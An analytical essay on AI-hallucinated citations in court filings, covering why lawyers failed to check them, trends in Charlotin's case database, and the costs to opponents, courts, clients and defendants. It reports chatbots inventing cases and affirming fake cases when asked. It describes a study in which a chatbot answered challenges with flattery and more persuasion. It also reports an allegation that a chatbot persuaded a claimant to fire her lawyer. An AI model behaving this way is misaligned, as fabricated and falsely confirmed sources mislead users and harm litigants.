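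*18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, from the news site 404 Media, collected lawyers' explanations in September 2025. Reporters started from Damien Charlotin's database, bought court records for dozens of cases and wrote to the lawyers involved. The lawyers most often blamed their assistants. Others blamed a short deadline, vertigo, malware or the recent death of a husband. One lawyer in California had spent about fifteen minutes on an AI-written petition that he called a "legal experiment". He knew what he was doing, so overreliance does not describe his case.

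A lawyer facing a penalty has good reason to plead ignorance, because admitting that he knew the risk would bring him closer to the bad faith that the judge punished in *Mata*. The explanations given to judges therefore probably overstate ignorance and understate the wish to save effort.

### When a check seems worth making

A simple calculation helps to separate the causes. Suppose a lawyer thinks only of his own interests. He will check a brief if

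p × d × L > c

where p is how likely he thinks it is that the brief contains a fake, d is the chance that someone finds it, L is what he then loses, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose checking ten citations takes a lawyer half an hour and his time is worth $300 an hour, so c is $150. Suppose also that L is $5,000, the penalty in *Mata*, and that p, the chance of a fake, is 49%, the upper estimate for a ten-citation brief by GPT-5.1. Checking is worth the cost if he thinks the chance of discovery is above about 6%. But if he believes a fake is only 1% likely, because a company he trusts sells the tool, his expected loss is at most $50 even if discovery is certain, so checking looks like a waste of money.

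Few people calculate whether checking a citation is worth the effort, and the duty to read what one cites does not depend on that calculation. But it helps distinguish four causes of an unchecked brief. Some people do not know that the tool invents cases, so they see no risk. Others know that it can, but underestimate the risk with this tool or on this task. Others know the risk but skip the check to save effort, betting that nobody will find the fake or that the penalty will be small. Others have no means to check.

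### Not knowing that the tool invents cases

Steven Schwartz said in 2023 that he had not known chatbots could invent cases, which was believable for his first filing. Lawyers were still giving this explanation in 2025. A California appeals court fined one lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which nearly all the quotations were false. He had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and told the court he had not known that such tools often make up legal sources. A lawyer in South Carolina admitted to "haste and a naïve understanding of the technology".

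Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States and found high awareness of AI mistakes. Many respondents said they checked the output, for example against other online sources. People tend to report better habits than they have, and some of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI products. People may also know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing that they invent court cases. Still, the survey makes it harder to believe that ignorance explains most of the recent cases.

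A warning can help users who do not know that chatbots can invent cases. It is most useful if it appears when a user asks for cases and states specifically that a case may not exist, but it can do little for lawyers who already know this.

### Not expecting it from this tool

In *Hill v. Workday*, a former in-house lawyer at the software company Workday sued it for discrimination in federal court in California. In July 2025 his lawyers cited "South Pointe Wholesale, Inc. v. Vilardi", supposedly a 2017 decision by a federal court in New York. Katherine Cervantes, who signed the brief, later produced a decision from a Kentucky court with the same name but a different docket number and date.

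Cervantes testified that she had used CoCounsel, an AI research tool that Thomson Reuters sells through Westlaw. Her firm had just acquired it, and she was using it for the first time. She had asked a paralegal to review the citations and had not looked at the one in question herself. In his *Order re Response to Order to Show Cause* (2025), Magistrate Judge Peter Kang of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called it a "Frankensteinian legal citation", assembled from parts that did not match. He thought a copying error highly improbable, but did not decide whether CoCounsel or some other program had produced the citation. None of the 20 errors by legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues described in detail was an invented case, which is another reason to leave the question open.

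Lenden Webb, who owned the firm and supervised Cervantes, testified that he had read Thomson Reuters's disclaimer about the tool's accuracy, but that a sales representative had told him there was "no way" it could produce hallucinations. The judge did not report the company's side. If Webb's account is right, the representative's promise contradicted the written warning and was more convenient to believe.

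Webb had not read the brief. In a second order, *Order re Response to Order to Show Cause by Attorney Webb* (2026), Kang fined him $1,001, to be paid personally, and required him to take four hours of classes on supervision and AI. Webb had called the fake citation a "single and isolated event", but Kang did not accept this as an excuse. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026), it appears rare for a judge to punish a lawyer mainly for failing to supervise.

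Other lawyers trusted a legal brand. 404 Media quoted one in Louisiana who had checked her citations with Westlaw Precision, without realizing that it included AI research. A lawyer in Washington, D.C., had used Westlaw for twenty years, then switched to Lexis and its AI product. He had never had a problem with the product and ignored its warning to double-check. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues had predicted this dependence on a usually reliable tool.

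A more surprising case involved the lawyers defending Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Music publishers including Concord were suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and a lawyer at its law firm, Latham & Watkins, had used Google to find a real statistics article supporting the testimony of Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist. Dukanovic (2025) explained in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* that she gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors.

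People at the firm did check the citation. They opened the link, confirmed that the article supported the point, and corrected the volume and page numbers, but they did not notice that the title and authors were false. They also missed wording errors in two other citations that Claude had formatted. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen, in her *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), called the false citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination". She accepted that nobody had handed their judgment over to the AI, because a person had found the real article. But she could not see how a human check had missed a completely different title, and she struck the paragraph that relied on the citation. The publishers replied in Concord Music (2025) that nobody had yet explained how Chen prepared her testimony or how much she had used Claude.

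Lawyers defending the maker of Claude almost certainly knew that language models make things up, but this general knowledge did not help them see where it would happen. Dukanovic did not describe what she expected, but formatting a citation from a link seems like a clerical task, and people probably associate invention with research. Her colleagues then checked whether the article supported the testimony, because that was what they thought might be wrong.

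General warnings therefore do little to address this cause. Buyers need error rates for the particular product and task, and salespeople should not contradict the disclaimer. Firms can also require the same check for every citation, so that nobody has to guess which tools are safe. For formatting, copying the title and authors from the publisher's page is better than having a model rewrite them.

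### Knowing the risk and saving the effort

An Indiana lawyer quoted by 404 Media had three days to file a brief. He asked his paralegal to write it and did not have time to review the draft carefully. A Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free hired an outside paralegal, read the paralegal's draft and filed it without looking at the cases. A Texas lawyer, frustrated by computer trouble and his assistant's absence, did the same with a law clerk's draft.

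Lawyers who relied on a colleague's draft had often not used a chatbot themselves, and some did not know that anyone had. Lawyers have long relied on colleagues in this way. Before chatbots, a draft might contain a wrong page number or a weak case, but a clerk was unlikely to have made up an entire decision. Chatbots made it riskier to rely on a draft without checking it, but the draft looked the same as before.

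*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) found a similar complaint in other offices. Of roughly a thousand respondents, 73 objected to colleagues who passed on AI output without reviewing it. One said a polished draft can mislead because "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". Fourteen others complained about colleagues who passed on AI output with only a request to verify it, which left the recipient to do the checking.

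Large, wealthy firms can also fail to check citations. The ABA Journal reported that K&L Gates, one of the largest American law firms, and a second firm had to pay $31,100 over a brief with "bogus AI research". The retired judge who imposed the penalty called the episode "a collective debacle" and did not punish any individual lawyer. When several people handle a brief, each can easily assume that another has read the cases.

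This kind of carelessness also existed before chatbots. In *Hill*, Kang cited a 1988 decision in which the Fifth Circuit upheld sanctions for "citing to nonexistent rules of law". This supports the judges' view that the fault lies with whoever signs the filing, although a few old examples cannot show whether such carelessness was ever common.

If lawyers know the risk and skip the check anyway, the remedy is to penalize them or to adopt office rules that can make a skipped check more obvious. The Texas lawyer now requires his staff to give him a printout of every case they cite, with the relevant passage marked. Such a rule also catches misrepresented cases, and it fits the findings of Le and Kunz because it makes a particular person accountable for the check. Kang noticed that Webb promised training and software for his staff, but no new procedure for checking citations himself before they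 went out under his name.

### Having no means to check

Lack of a paid database is a weak excuse for a lawyer. Schwartz knew of free websites, and K&L Gates and Webb's firm filed invented citations even though they had paid tools.

People who represent themselves have a better excuse than lawyers for not checking. Many trial court decisions never appear in a printed reporter, and lawyers cite them by their number in a commercial database. The fake citation in *Hill* had the number "2017 WL 11570668", in which "WL" stands for Westlaw. Someone without a subscription cannot look that number up directly, and would need to know how to search a free site by docket number or party name. If nothing turns up, the site may just not have the decision. Checking whether a real case supports the point it is cited for is even harder.

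Warnings and penalties are mostly useless for these people, who may have no way to act on them. Free and complete access to court decisions would help, as would a court clerk or a public program that confirms whether a cited case exists. Even then, someone would have to explain what the case means.

### Convincing answers and the few minutes a check takes

Users are not solely to blame for failing to check, because the product also affects whether they do. Dahl and colleagues found that chatbots tend to confirm that fake cases exist. Le and Kunz think that fluent writing gives employees a false sense of security. Axios described a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group staff challenged a chatbot's mistakes. The chatbot responded with more persuasion, including flattery, instead of correcting itself. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing". A careful user who questions an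 answer may therefore become more convinced of it.

There is less evidence for the effect of fluency in particular. The chatbot's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments were always confident, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have rejected hesitant ones. In *Mata*, the chatbot's best-known assurance probably came after the filings. But a company that sells a question-answering program can expect people to believe the answers, and it knows the error rate better than they do.

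Judges reply that checking citations is quick. The Indiana lawyer with the three-day deadline was told by his judge that it would have taken "only a few minutes". For invented cases, this is a very strong reply to a lawyer who pleads lack of time, because anyone who can spend three days on a brief, or pay someone else to write it, can spend half an hour making sure that the cases exist.

The reply is weaker for misrepresented cases. Reading ten opinions properly can take most of a day, and Axios pointed out that checking can use up the hours an AI tool saves. A lawyer still owes the court that reading, but the tool is then worth less than its advertising suggests. The reply also doesn't address people who saw no reason to check, since even a very short check seems pointless to someone who trusts the answer. Webb's trust in a salesperson does not excuse his failure to read the brief, but if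 the salesperson did promise that hallucinations were impossible, the seller shares the blame.

### What a laboratory could have found before release

The experiments by Shaw and Nave required a chatbot, hidden instructions and some questions with known answers. OpenAI had a suitable model by 2020 and could have given fifty lawyers a research task, access to a legal database and a chatbot that sometimes invented cases, then recorded how many looked up the cases. The lawyers could have been told the purpose of the test only afterwards, which answers the argument that a small trial would have failed because its participants were on their guard.

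Such a test would have shown how many lawyers did not know that the program invents cases, and roughly how many skipped checking to save effort. It would probably have underestimated the second group, because people work more carefully when they know that someone will see the result. No experiment was needed to show that people lacked the means to check, since anyone could find out what a Westlaw subscription costs and that most people do not have one.

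Misplaced trust in a particular tool would have been harder to study in advance. CoCounsel did not exist before ChatGPT, and no laboratory could have tested what its salespeople would promise. The companies that later sold such tools were well placed to study this trust, since they could ask customers what they expected and listen to their own sales calls.

A laboratory also could not have shown how people would behave after years of publicity. In Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington, was "surprised that people are still doing this". Her surprise makes sense if the cause was ignorance, and in 2023 it was reasonable to expect that news about *Mata* would inform people and end most of the problem. But publicity does much less when people trust the tool too much, want to save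 effort or lack access to a legal database.

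## How many court cases there are, and whether the number is falling

The number of court cases involving invented citations rose for more than two years after *Mata* and seems to have started falling only in 2026. It should have dropped soon after *Mata* if lawyers had filed invented citations only because they didn't know that chatbots make them up. Most evidence of the trend comes from Damien Charlotin's database, so the apparent fall is only as reliable as his way of counting.

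### How Charlotin finds and counts cases

Charlotin collects decisions in which a judge or tribunal has written about fake citations; he does not search court filings for them. He began in April 2025 and worked backward. One of his oldest entries is from April 2023, two months before Judge Castel's sanctions order, when a Brazilian electoral court fined a lawyer who had filed a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT.

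He relies on referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details, according to Robert. In a run of 50 entries from November 4 to 17, 2025, 12 credit an outside source, and eight of those credit the same person.

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds, or implies, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not supposed to be enough, but he makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He calls this "a judgment call on my part". One example is *Warfield v. Morehouse Truck Line*, in which a federal court in Tennessee noted the trucking company's complaint about nonexistent citations, imposed no sanction, and dismissed the case for an unrelated reason.

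The database normally counts each court decision once, however many fakes it involves. *Mata*, with ten invented decisions recorded, adds no more to the total than a case with one. The database also covers false quotations, misrepresented authority, repealed laws and fake evidence. Of the 50 November 2025 entries, 39 involve something invented, and the other 11 involve only real sources that were misquoted, misdescribed or out of date.

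### From 120 cases to 2,334

The totals below come from the database, some of them through other sources, including Cronkite News (2025) and Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. The last column is the average number of cases Charlotin added per day since the date in the row above.

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | about 120 | |
| October 28, 2025 | 486 | about 2 |
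| December 29, 2025 | 712 | 3.6 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 | about 5 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | about 5 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

Charlotin also gave Robert a count for each quarter of 2026:

| Period | Cases | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April to June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July to September | 376 | 4.1 |
| October 1 to about November 23 | 117 | 2.2 |

The quarterly figures evidently group decisions by the date they were issued, not the date he found them. They add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. But he had listed only 712 by late December 2025, so he must have found about 230 of the older ones after that.

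Those late finds raise the count for 2025. Bloomberg Government reported that about 90% of the 712 decisions dated from 2025, so earlier years contributed only about 70. If nearly all the late finds belong to 2025, that year had about 870 decisions. The first nine months of 2026 had 1,273, so the number rose from 2025 to 2026 even though it fell during 2026.

### Steady growth, according to other counts

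In June 2026 Liu and colleagues wrote that filings with invented citations were "growing steadily". Their chart shows a cumulative total, which can only go up. A month earlier, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they had described fake citations as appearing "at an accelerating rate". An accelerating rate would make the cumulative curve steeper over time. The curve did get steeper through 2025, but on Charlotin's figures it had stopped getting steeper by the spring of 2026.

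Their count also doesn't independently check his, because they merged his data with their own. They couldn't have seen most of the decline, which came after they wrote. By June the only sign of it was a slightly lower count in the second quarter than in the first, and the second quarter wasn't over.

The earlier rise is better supported than the later decline. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025), which drew on the company's own analysis of court opinions, found a sevenfold increase in 2025. In February 2026, during what turned out to be the worst quarter so far, the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The only evidence for a decline since then is Charlotin's list.

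### What could lower the count

A bad filing reaches the database only if someone notices the error, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Roughly,

listed cases = F × d × w × f

where F is the number of filings with invented or misrepresented authority, d is the share that an opponent or judge notices, w is the share of those that a judge discusses in a decision, and f is the share of those decisions that Charlotin finds. The count fell by 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026. If d, w and f had each fallen by just under 7%, it would have dropped that much with no change in the number of bad filings.

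Charlotin has had the least time to find the newest decisions, so the number on his list would fall at the end even if the true number had held steady. This probably explains most of the fourth-quarter drop, when the daily figure fell by almost half, but it explains less of the earlier decline.

When Demir used the database in October 2026, it held 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026. That total dates his copy to about the middle of the month. By November 23, the database held 1,273 decisions from the first three quarters of 2026 alone. If about 20 of the decisions in Demir's copy were from October, Charlotin had added only about 30 to the first three quarters in roughly five weeks. The third quarter would need 86 more to match the first. Late finds also seem to dwindle, since Charlotin added only five decisions from before 2026 over the same five weeks. The number of decisions therefore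 probably did fall between winter and late summer, though by somewhat less than 19%.

A change in the tools for finding cases could also affect Charlotin's count. Westlaw and Lexis both put a warning above decisions that discuss invented authority. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes an alert that searched for Westlaw's wording and stopped working when Westlaw changed it. Thomson Reuters searched Westlaw for nonexistent cases in July 2025 and found 22 in about a month, while Charlotin was adding two or three a day by that September. The two counts cover different places and months, but a single search probably misses a lot.

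Fatigue is unlikely to explain a decline that began in the spring. He had complained in December 2025 that the work was getting to be too much, but he kept adding about five cases a day until October 2026.

Invented citations were news in 2023 but are now routine, and a judge who doesn't plan to punish anyone has little reason to write about them. In the November 2025 entries, the outcome column is blank for 21 of the 50 court cases and lists only a warning for another 11. If some judges in such cases had stopped mentioning the invented citations, the count would have dropped.

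UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a case that nearly disappeared in this way. A creditor's lawyer had filed a brief in the Seventh Circuit, and the majority only reminded her side to "exercise care and diligence". Judge David Hamilton, dissenting, wrote of "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" and wanted sanctions. Without his dissent, a search for "hallucinated" would have missed the decision. One case can't show that judges are leaving the word out more often, and no one seems to have measured whether they are.

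Calvert and the Fifth Circuit both describe a shift from invented cases to false quotations and false statements of law, which are harder to see. Charlotin counts those too, so a shift would lower his total only if opponents and judges overlooked more of them.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Delaware court ruled on a lawyer who had removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false legal claims in place. A lawyer who had paraphrased from the beginning might not have been caught, because a false paraphrase doesn't give the other side exact words to search for.

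The database shows little sign of a large shift in the share of entries that involve misrepresentation. It appears in 21 of the 50 entries from November 2025, or 42%, and Demir's figures for the whole database a year later also give 42%. But a sample of 50 could easily be off by ten percentage points or more, and neither figure includes the errors that matter here, which are the ones nobody noticed.

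Charlotin's preferred explanation is that the tools have improved. But more people are also going to court without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million federal civil cases filed between fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. The average number filed by people representing themselves rose from 4,152 a quarter before ChatGPT's release to 6,423 after it, and the increase was still speeding up in 2025. If bad filings became rarer in 2026 while more people were using chatbots to write filings, the tools or their users must have improved faster than the count suggests.

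The timing fits this explanation poorly, though. In *Mata*, almost four months passed between the filing and the sanctions order. If that delay is typical, decisions from summer 2026 mostly concern filings written in the spring, when GPT-5.1 was only a few months old. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best model of 2024. Wider use of chatbots that search the web before answering could resolve this conflict, but nobody has shown that it did.

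Fear of sanctions could also have made people more careful. If so, the decline should be steeper among lawyers, who read about sanctions and could lose their licenses, than among people filing their first lawsuit. The quarterly totals don't separate the two groups.

Better tools seem the most likely main cause, because they would help everyone at once, including people who have never heard of a sanction. But there is little evidence, and the database would look the same if judges were noticing or mentioning somewhat fewer invented citations.

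### Invented cases without proof of AI

The AI tool column in Charlotin's database lists a specific tool for only four of the 50 November 2025 entries, ChatGPT for three and Google's AI Overview for one. The column reads "Unidentified" for another eight and "Implied" for the remaining 38.

A court's implication that AI was used can be weak, as an early example shows. In May 2023 a court in Western Australia dismissed the appeal of a Mr. Nash, who had no lawyer and had cited fictitious authorities. The judges wrote only that he might have had some assistance, "including, perhaps, from an artificial intelligence program such as Chat GPT".

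When a case is invented, it is usually reasonable to infer that a chatbot was used. Fabricated citations were rare before chatbots, and few people would take the trouble to make up a case name, a reporter and a page number by hand, though Liu and colleagues mention a 2009 order from the federal court in Puerto Rico that discusses one. The inference is much weaker for false quotations and misdescribed holdings, because lawyers have always made those errors without chatbots. None of the 11 entries from November that lack an invented source includes the name of a tool.

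In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a criminal appeal in which a lawyer's brief cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked the citations well enough and could not explain where they came from, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that section of the brief. The court struck the citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide how the false citations got into the brief, because a lawyer has to verify citations whatever their source.

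A different tracker, run by the firm Axis Intelligence, listed the case as an AI incident, although its published rules exclude decisions that don't establish where a fake citation came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), which reported the mistake, also pointed out that the lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI wasn't involved. She may be telling the truth, or she may have unknowingly copied citations that a colleague had generated with AI.

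The British barrister Matthew Lee's (2026) list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee warns readers that it includes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and that it counts research entries, which may not each correspond to a separate judgment. By his provisional count, 24% concern employment tribunals, 21% the First-tier Tribunal (which hears disputes with government bodies, among others), 17% the High Court and 16% the Upper Tribunal.

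When Lee began writing about these cases in February 2025, he knew of two or three in the UK and expected better technology to have mostly solved the problem by now. "I was proved wrong," he wrote, three weeks before Charlotin told Robert that better technology was solving it. Lee's list can't settle the disagreement because it gives only a total, and the 13 additions in one article might reflect more cases in the tribunals that autumn or just more searching.

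Lee's total does not show that British lawyers are more careful than American ones. Charlotin's coverage is best for the United States because court information is easier to get there, and 34 of the 50 November entries are American. Canada has a free national database of decisions, which should make invented cases easier to catch and count. A country whose courts seldom publish their decisions could have many fake citations but almost no entries.

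### One in 41,000, or one in 170

Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, and Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) suggested that the 719 then on his list could be seen as a tiny share of American litigation. Clio's figure of one case per 41,000 lawsuits supports this view. It is based on about 955 American cases and the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023. Those lawsuits contain about 200 million filings, so the rate per filing is closer to one in 200,000.

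This comparison makes the problem look smaller than it is. Most of those 40 million cases are probably routine matters, such as unpaid debts and evictions, in which nobody cites a precedent, so they can't contain a fake citation. Most of the 40 million also date from before invented citations became common.

The comparison is fairer for federal courts, because arguments from precedent are a larger part of their work. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counted more than 220 federal cases involving AI misuse in the first quarter of 2026. Cohen-Sasson's data show an average of 37,765 new federal civil cases a quarter since ChatGPT's release. That is about one documented case for every 170 new lawsuits.

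This figure is rough and probably a little too high, because some of the 220 may be criminal cases, appeals or prisoners' petitions, which aren't among the 37,765. Even half this ratio would be more than a hundred times Clio's. Invented citations are rare across all American courts, but a federal judge with a few hundred civil cases can expect to see one.

Both figures leave out false citations that nobody noticed or wrote about. If courts discuss only one in ten of the filings that contain false authority, the federal figure would be about one lawsuit in 17, which would be hard to call "not many". If they discuss half, it would be one in 85. Charlotin agrees that many go undetected, so his judgment depends on how many, which he doesn't know.

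### Checking a random sample of filings

Researchers could measure that number directly by drawing briefs at random from court dockets, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and looking up every citation. They would record invented cases, false quotations and misrepresented holdings separately. They would also include briefs from before November 2022, because some errors have nothing to do with chatbots.

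If one brief in 170 contains an invented case, a sample of 5,000 briefs would include about 29 such briefs, enough to place the true rate between roughly one in 250 and one in 120. At ten citations per brief, the sample would contain 50,000 citations, too many to check by hand but manageable with software.

Liu and colleagues found that about 10% of the real citations in the briefs they collected were missing from CourtListener, and that their GPT-5 checker wrongly flagged a quarter of such citations as false. At that rate, checking 50,000 citations would produce about 1,300 false alarms, which someone would have to look up in Westlaw to separate them from the few dozen fakes. This would take about 65 hours at three minutes each, and checking for misrepresented holdings would take far longer.

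Nobody appears to have published such a study. Liu and colleagues used excerpts from 245 real appellate briefs, but the briefs date from 2012 to 2021, and the researchers were testing whether software could find errors they had planted. Cohen-Sasson came closer by scoring 12,842 complaints (the papers that start a lawsuit) filed by people without lawyers. The scores measured three features of AI-style writing, and the threshold was set using complaints from before ChatGPT. After subtracting the share of older complaints that also scored above the threshold, Cohen-Sasson estimated that 13.9% of the freely written complaints filed since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI drafting.

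The flagged complaints cited more authority than the others, but the study did not check whether the citations were real. Checking them would be a natural next step, although complaints usually rely less on precedent than the briefs that follow.

*How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (Lawyer Ex Machina, 2026) describes a proposal by Oliver Roberts to require courts to report AI-related sanctions to the office that administers the federal courts. That would give a more reliable count of sanctions than one man can compile from searches and tips. It would still miss every fake citation that a judge overlooked, or noticed but did not sanction.

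A random sample would also be much better at measuring how common the problem is than at showing whether it is shrinking. To detect a 19% drop from a rate of one brief in 170 by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 70,000 briefs from each quarter, nearly twice the number of new federal civil cases. If the true rate is closer to one in 20, about 8,000 per quarter would be enough.

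## Who is harmed, and what it costs them

When Judge Castel punished Roberto Mata's lawyers in 2023, he listed the harms that fake opinions cause. The opponent wastes time and money exposing them, the court loses time it needs for other work, and the client may lose arguments based on real precedents. Castel also mentioned damage to the reputations of the judges and parties named in the fakes, cynicism about lawyers and courts, and the chance that someone will defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it is real. Later cases have provided figures for the cost to opponents and examples of the harm to clients, but the last harms on his list are still mostly guesses. He did not mention people without lawyers, who account for most of the known cases.

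### What opponents pay

In July 2025 an Alabama lawyer, Franklin Hollis Eaton, filed a response containing nonexistent cases and false quotations in a suit against a motorcoach resort's owners' association. Judge Terry Moorer later ordered him to pay the association's lawyers $55,597 for 218.9 hours of work. The award covered only the time they spent on his misstatements of law, although the judge had many other complaints about him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026) reprinted much of the order.

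A large part of the bill probably came from the way Eaton responded after his opponents caught him, since looking up the cases would not have taken 219 hours. The association's lawyers also asked for sanctions, and the dispute continued through two orders demanding an explanation. Eaton answered several times but never corrected all the false statements. A Georgia judge made a similar point in *Jackson v. Auto Owners Insurance Company* (2025). The insurer had paid its lawyers to deal with the false citations and to travel to a hearing. The judge thought the hearing would probably have been unnecessary if the other lawyer had explained himself fully when first ordered to.

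Days before the hearing on its lawyer's false citations, the law firm Gordon Rees repaid more than $55,000 to the firms representing a hospital and its lender in a bankruptcy case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*. Few opponents can count on being repaid, because each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers. The victim gets the money back only if a judge orders it or the other side volunteers. Avianca's lawyers never asked for their fees to be repaid. The published awards are good evidence of what a bad case costs, but they can't be used to estimate an average, because no figure is published for cheap cases or for fees that are never repaid.

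Recovering money is even harder when the other side has no lawyer and little money. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reported that one insurer has sued OpenAI instead. The insurer alleges that OpenAI's tool convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled.

### The court's time

Moorer accepted the 218.9 hours as reasonable because his own court had spent a similar amount of time checking Eaton's citations, drafting orders and reading his replies. At the same hourly rate, that time would cost taxpayers about another $55,000. Other litigants also lose time. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025, since updated), a study of public defenders, quotes a judge who complained that fabricated citations took time from litigants "many of whom wait years for a resolution." Bloomberg Government pointed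 out that a shortage of federal judges had already caused backlogs.

Nobody has added up the hours courts have spent on these cases, so the total can only be roughly estimated. By June 2026, Damien Charlotin's database listed 1,058 American cases. If courts spent an average of ten extra hours on each, the total would be about 10,600 hours, or five people working full time for a year. If every case had taken as long as Eaton's, the total would equal a year's work for more than 100 people. The lower figure is probably much closer, since many judges only issue a warning. Five working years is a small loss for the whole country over three years, but the burden is greater for a single judge who has to spend weeks on one lawyer's filings.

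### Clients who lose arguments or whole cases

Judge Castel wrote only that a client "may be deprived" of arguments based on real cases. Mata is a doubtful example of this harm, since a brief citing real cases would probably have lost too.

Clients in later cases have clearer grounds for complaint. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court threw out an appeal because a lawyer's briefs were "grossly deficient," and the justices attributed the briefs' false citations to AI (Berg, 2026, *Alabama Justices Toss Case Over Atty's AI-Hallucinated Briefs*). In Brazil's highest court, a lawyer filed a petition that still carried the mark of the writing program used to help produce it. The court rejected the petition, referred the lawyer to the bar, and ordered the client to pay double the court costs.

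Other judges have tried to protect the client. A Utah appeals court made a lawyer refund everything his client had paid for a petition that cited an invented case. A federal judge in Florida dismissed a motion with false citations but let the defense file it again without them. Moorer decided Eaton's case on its merits before he dealt with the sanctions, so they did not affect the result for Eaton's clients.

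The clients at risk tend to be people suing through a small firm. Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Half of the 129 law offices were solo practices, and another 40% had two to 25 lawyers. The false filings came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and from the defendant's in 31%. Her figures cover only lawyers who were caught, and she noted that small and solo practices dominate the American profession anyway. They still suggest that the typical client is not a large company with other lawyers who could repair the damage.

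No one has counted the clients who lost a claim they would otherwise have won. Researchers would need an experienced lawyer to judge what each client's lawyer could have argued using real citations, which is slow work and partly a matter of opinion.

### Criminal cases and Payne v. State

In October 2025, Pfefferkorn found no prosecutors among the American cases. By then, Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, Georgia, had used AI to draft a brief opposing a new trial for Hannah Payne, who was serving life in prison for murder. Leslie cited cases that did not exist and real ones that did not support her arguments. She also used AI to draft the order denying the new trial. Trial judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side, and on September 12, 2025, the judge issued an order that was largely Leslie's work and contained false citations.

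The problem emerged when Payne appealed. At the hearing in March 2026, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that the order cited at least five cases that didn't exist and at least five more that didn't support the points they were cited for, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Did a Clayton County prosecutor use artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. Leslie replied that she did not believe the citations had been in her draft. A week after the court ordered her to explain in writing, she admitted that she had used AI and had not checked its citations. She identified twelve more bad citations in her trial court briefs and withdrew nine from her brief on appeal.

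In its May 5, 2026, opinion in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, published on FindLaw, the Georgia Supreme Court complained that the misconduct had "sidetracked" it from deciding Payne's appeal. The justices canceled the trial court's order and told the judge to issue a new one that neither side had drafted. They also barred Leslie from practicing before them for six months.

Nothing in the opinion suggests that Payne should have won. The trial judge may have had good reasons for refusing a new trial, and may refuse again with real cases to support the decision. But because of mistakes by the office that prosecuted her, Payne still had no decision on her appeal almost eight months after that refusal and had to return to the trial court. Her case also shows that it matters who files a fake citation, because a judge can ignore one from a defendant and still decide the point correctly, but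 may rely on one from the state to keep someone in prison.

In Britain, the senior prosecutor Ravinder Dhillon cited a made-up case to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". According to a passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the Guardian understood that the made-up case came from an AI answer to an internet search.

New Mexico's Supreme Court held a lawyer in contempt over a brief in a murder appeal, KANW (2026) reported. The brief included witnesses and testimony that the lawyer's AI tool had invented. Looking up citations can expose a fake precedent but not an invented witness. A reader has to compare the brief with the trial record to find one. An appeals court depends on that record because it does not hear the witnesses again.

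### People without lawyers

People who represent themselves are the largest group in every count. The first row below comes from Pfefferkorn's analysis, the second from *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, and the third from UNC Law Library. All three evidently use Charlotin's data. The last row comes from a separate British list that Lee keeps.

| Place and date | Cases | People without lawyers | Lawyers |
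|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2025 | 274 | 58% | 42% |
| Worldwide, April 2026 | 1,345 | 60% | 38% |
| United States, June 2026 | 1,058 | about 60% | about 40% |
| United Kingdom, October 2026 | 100 | 64% | 18% |

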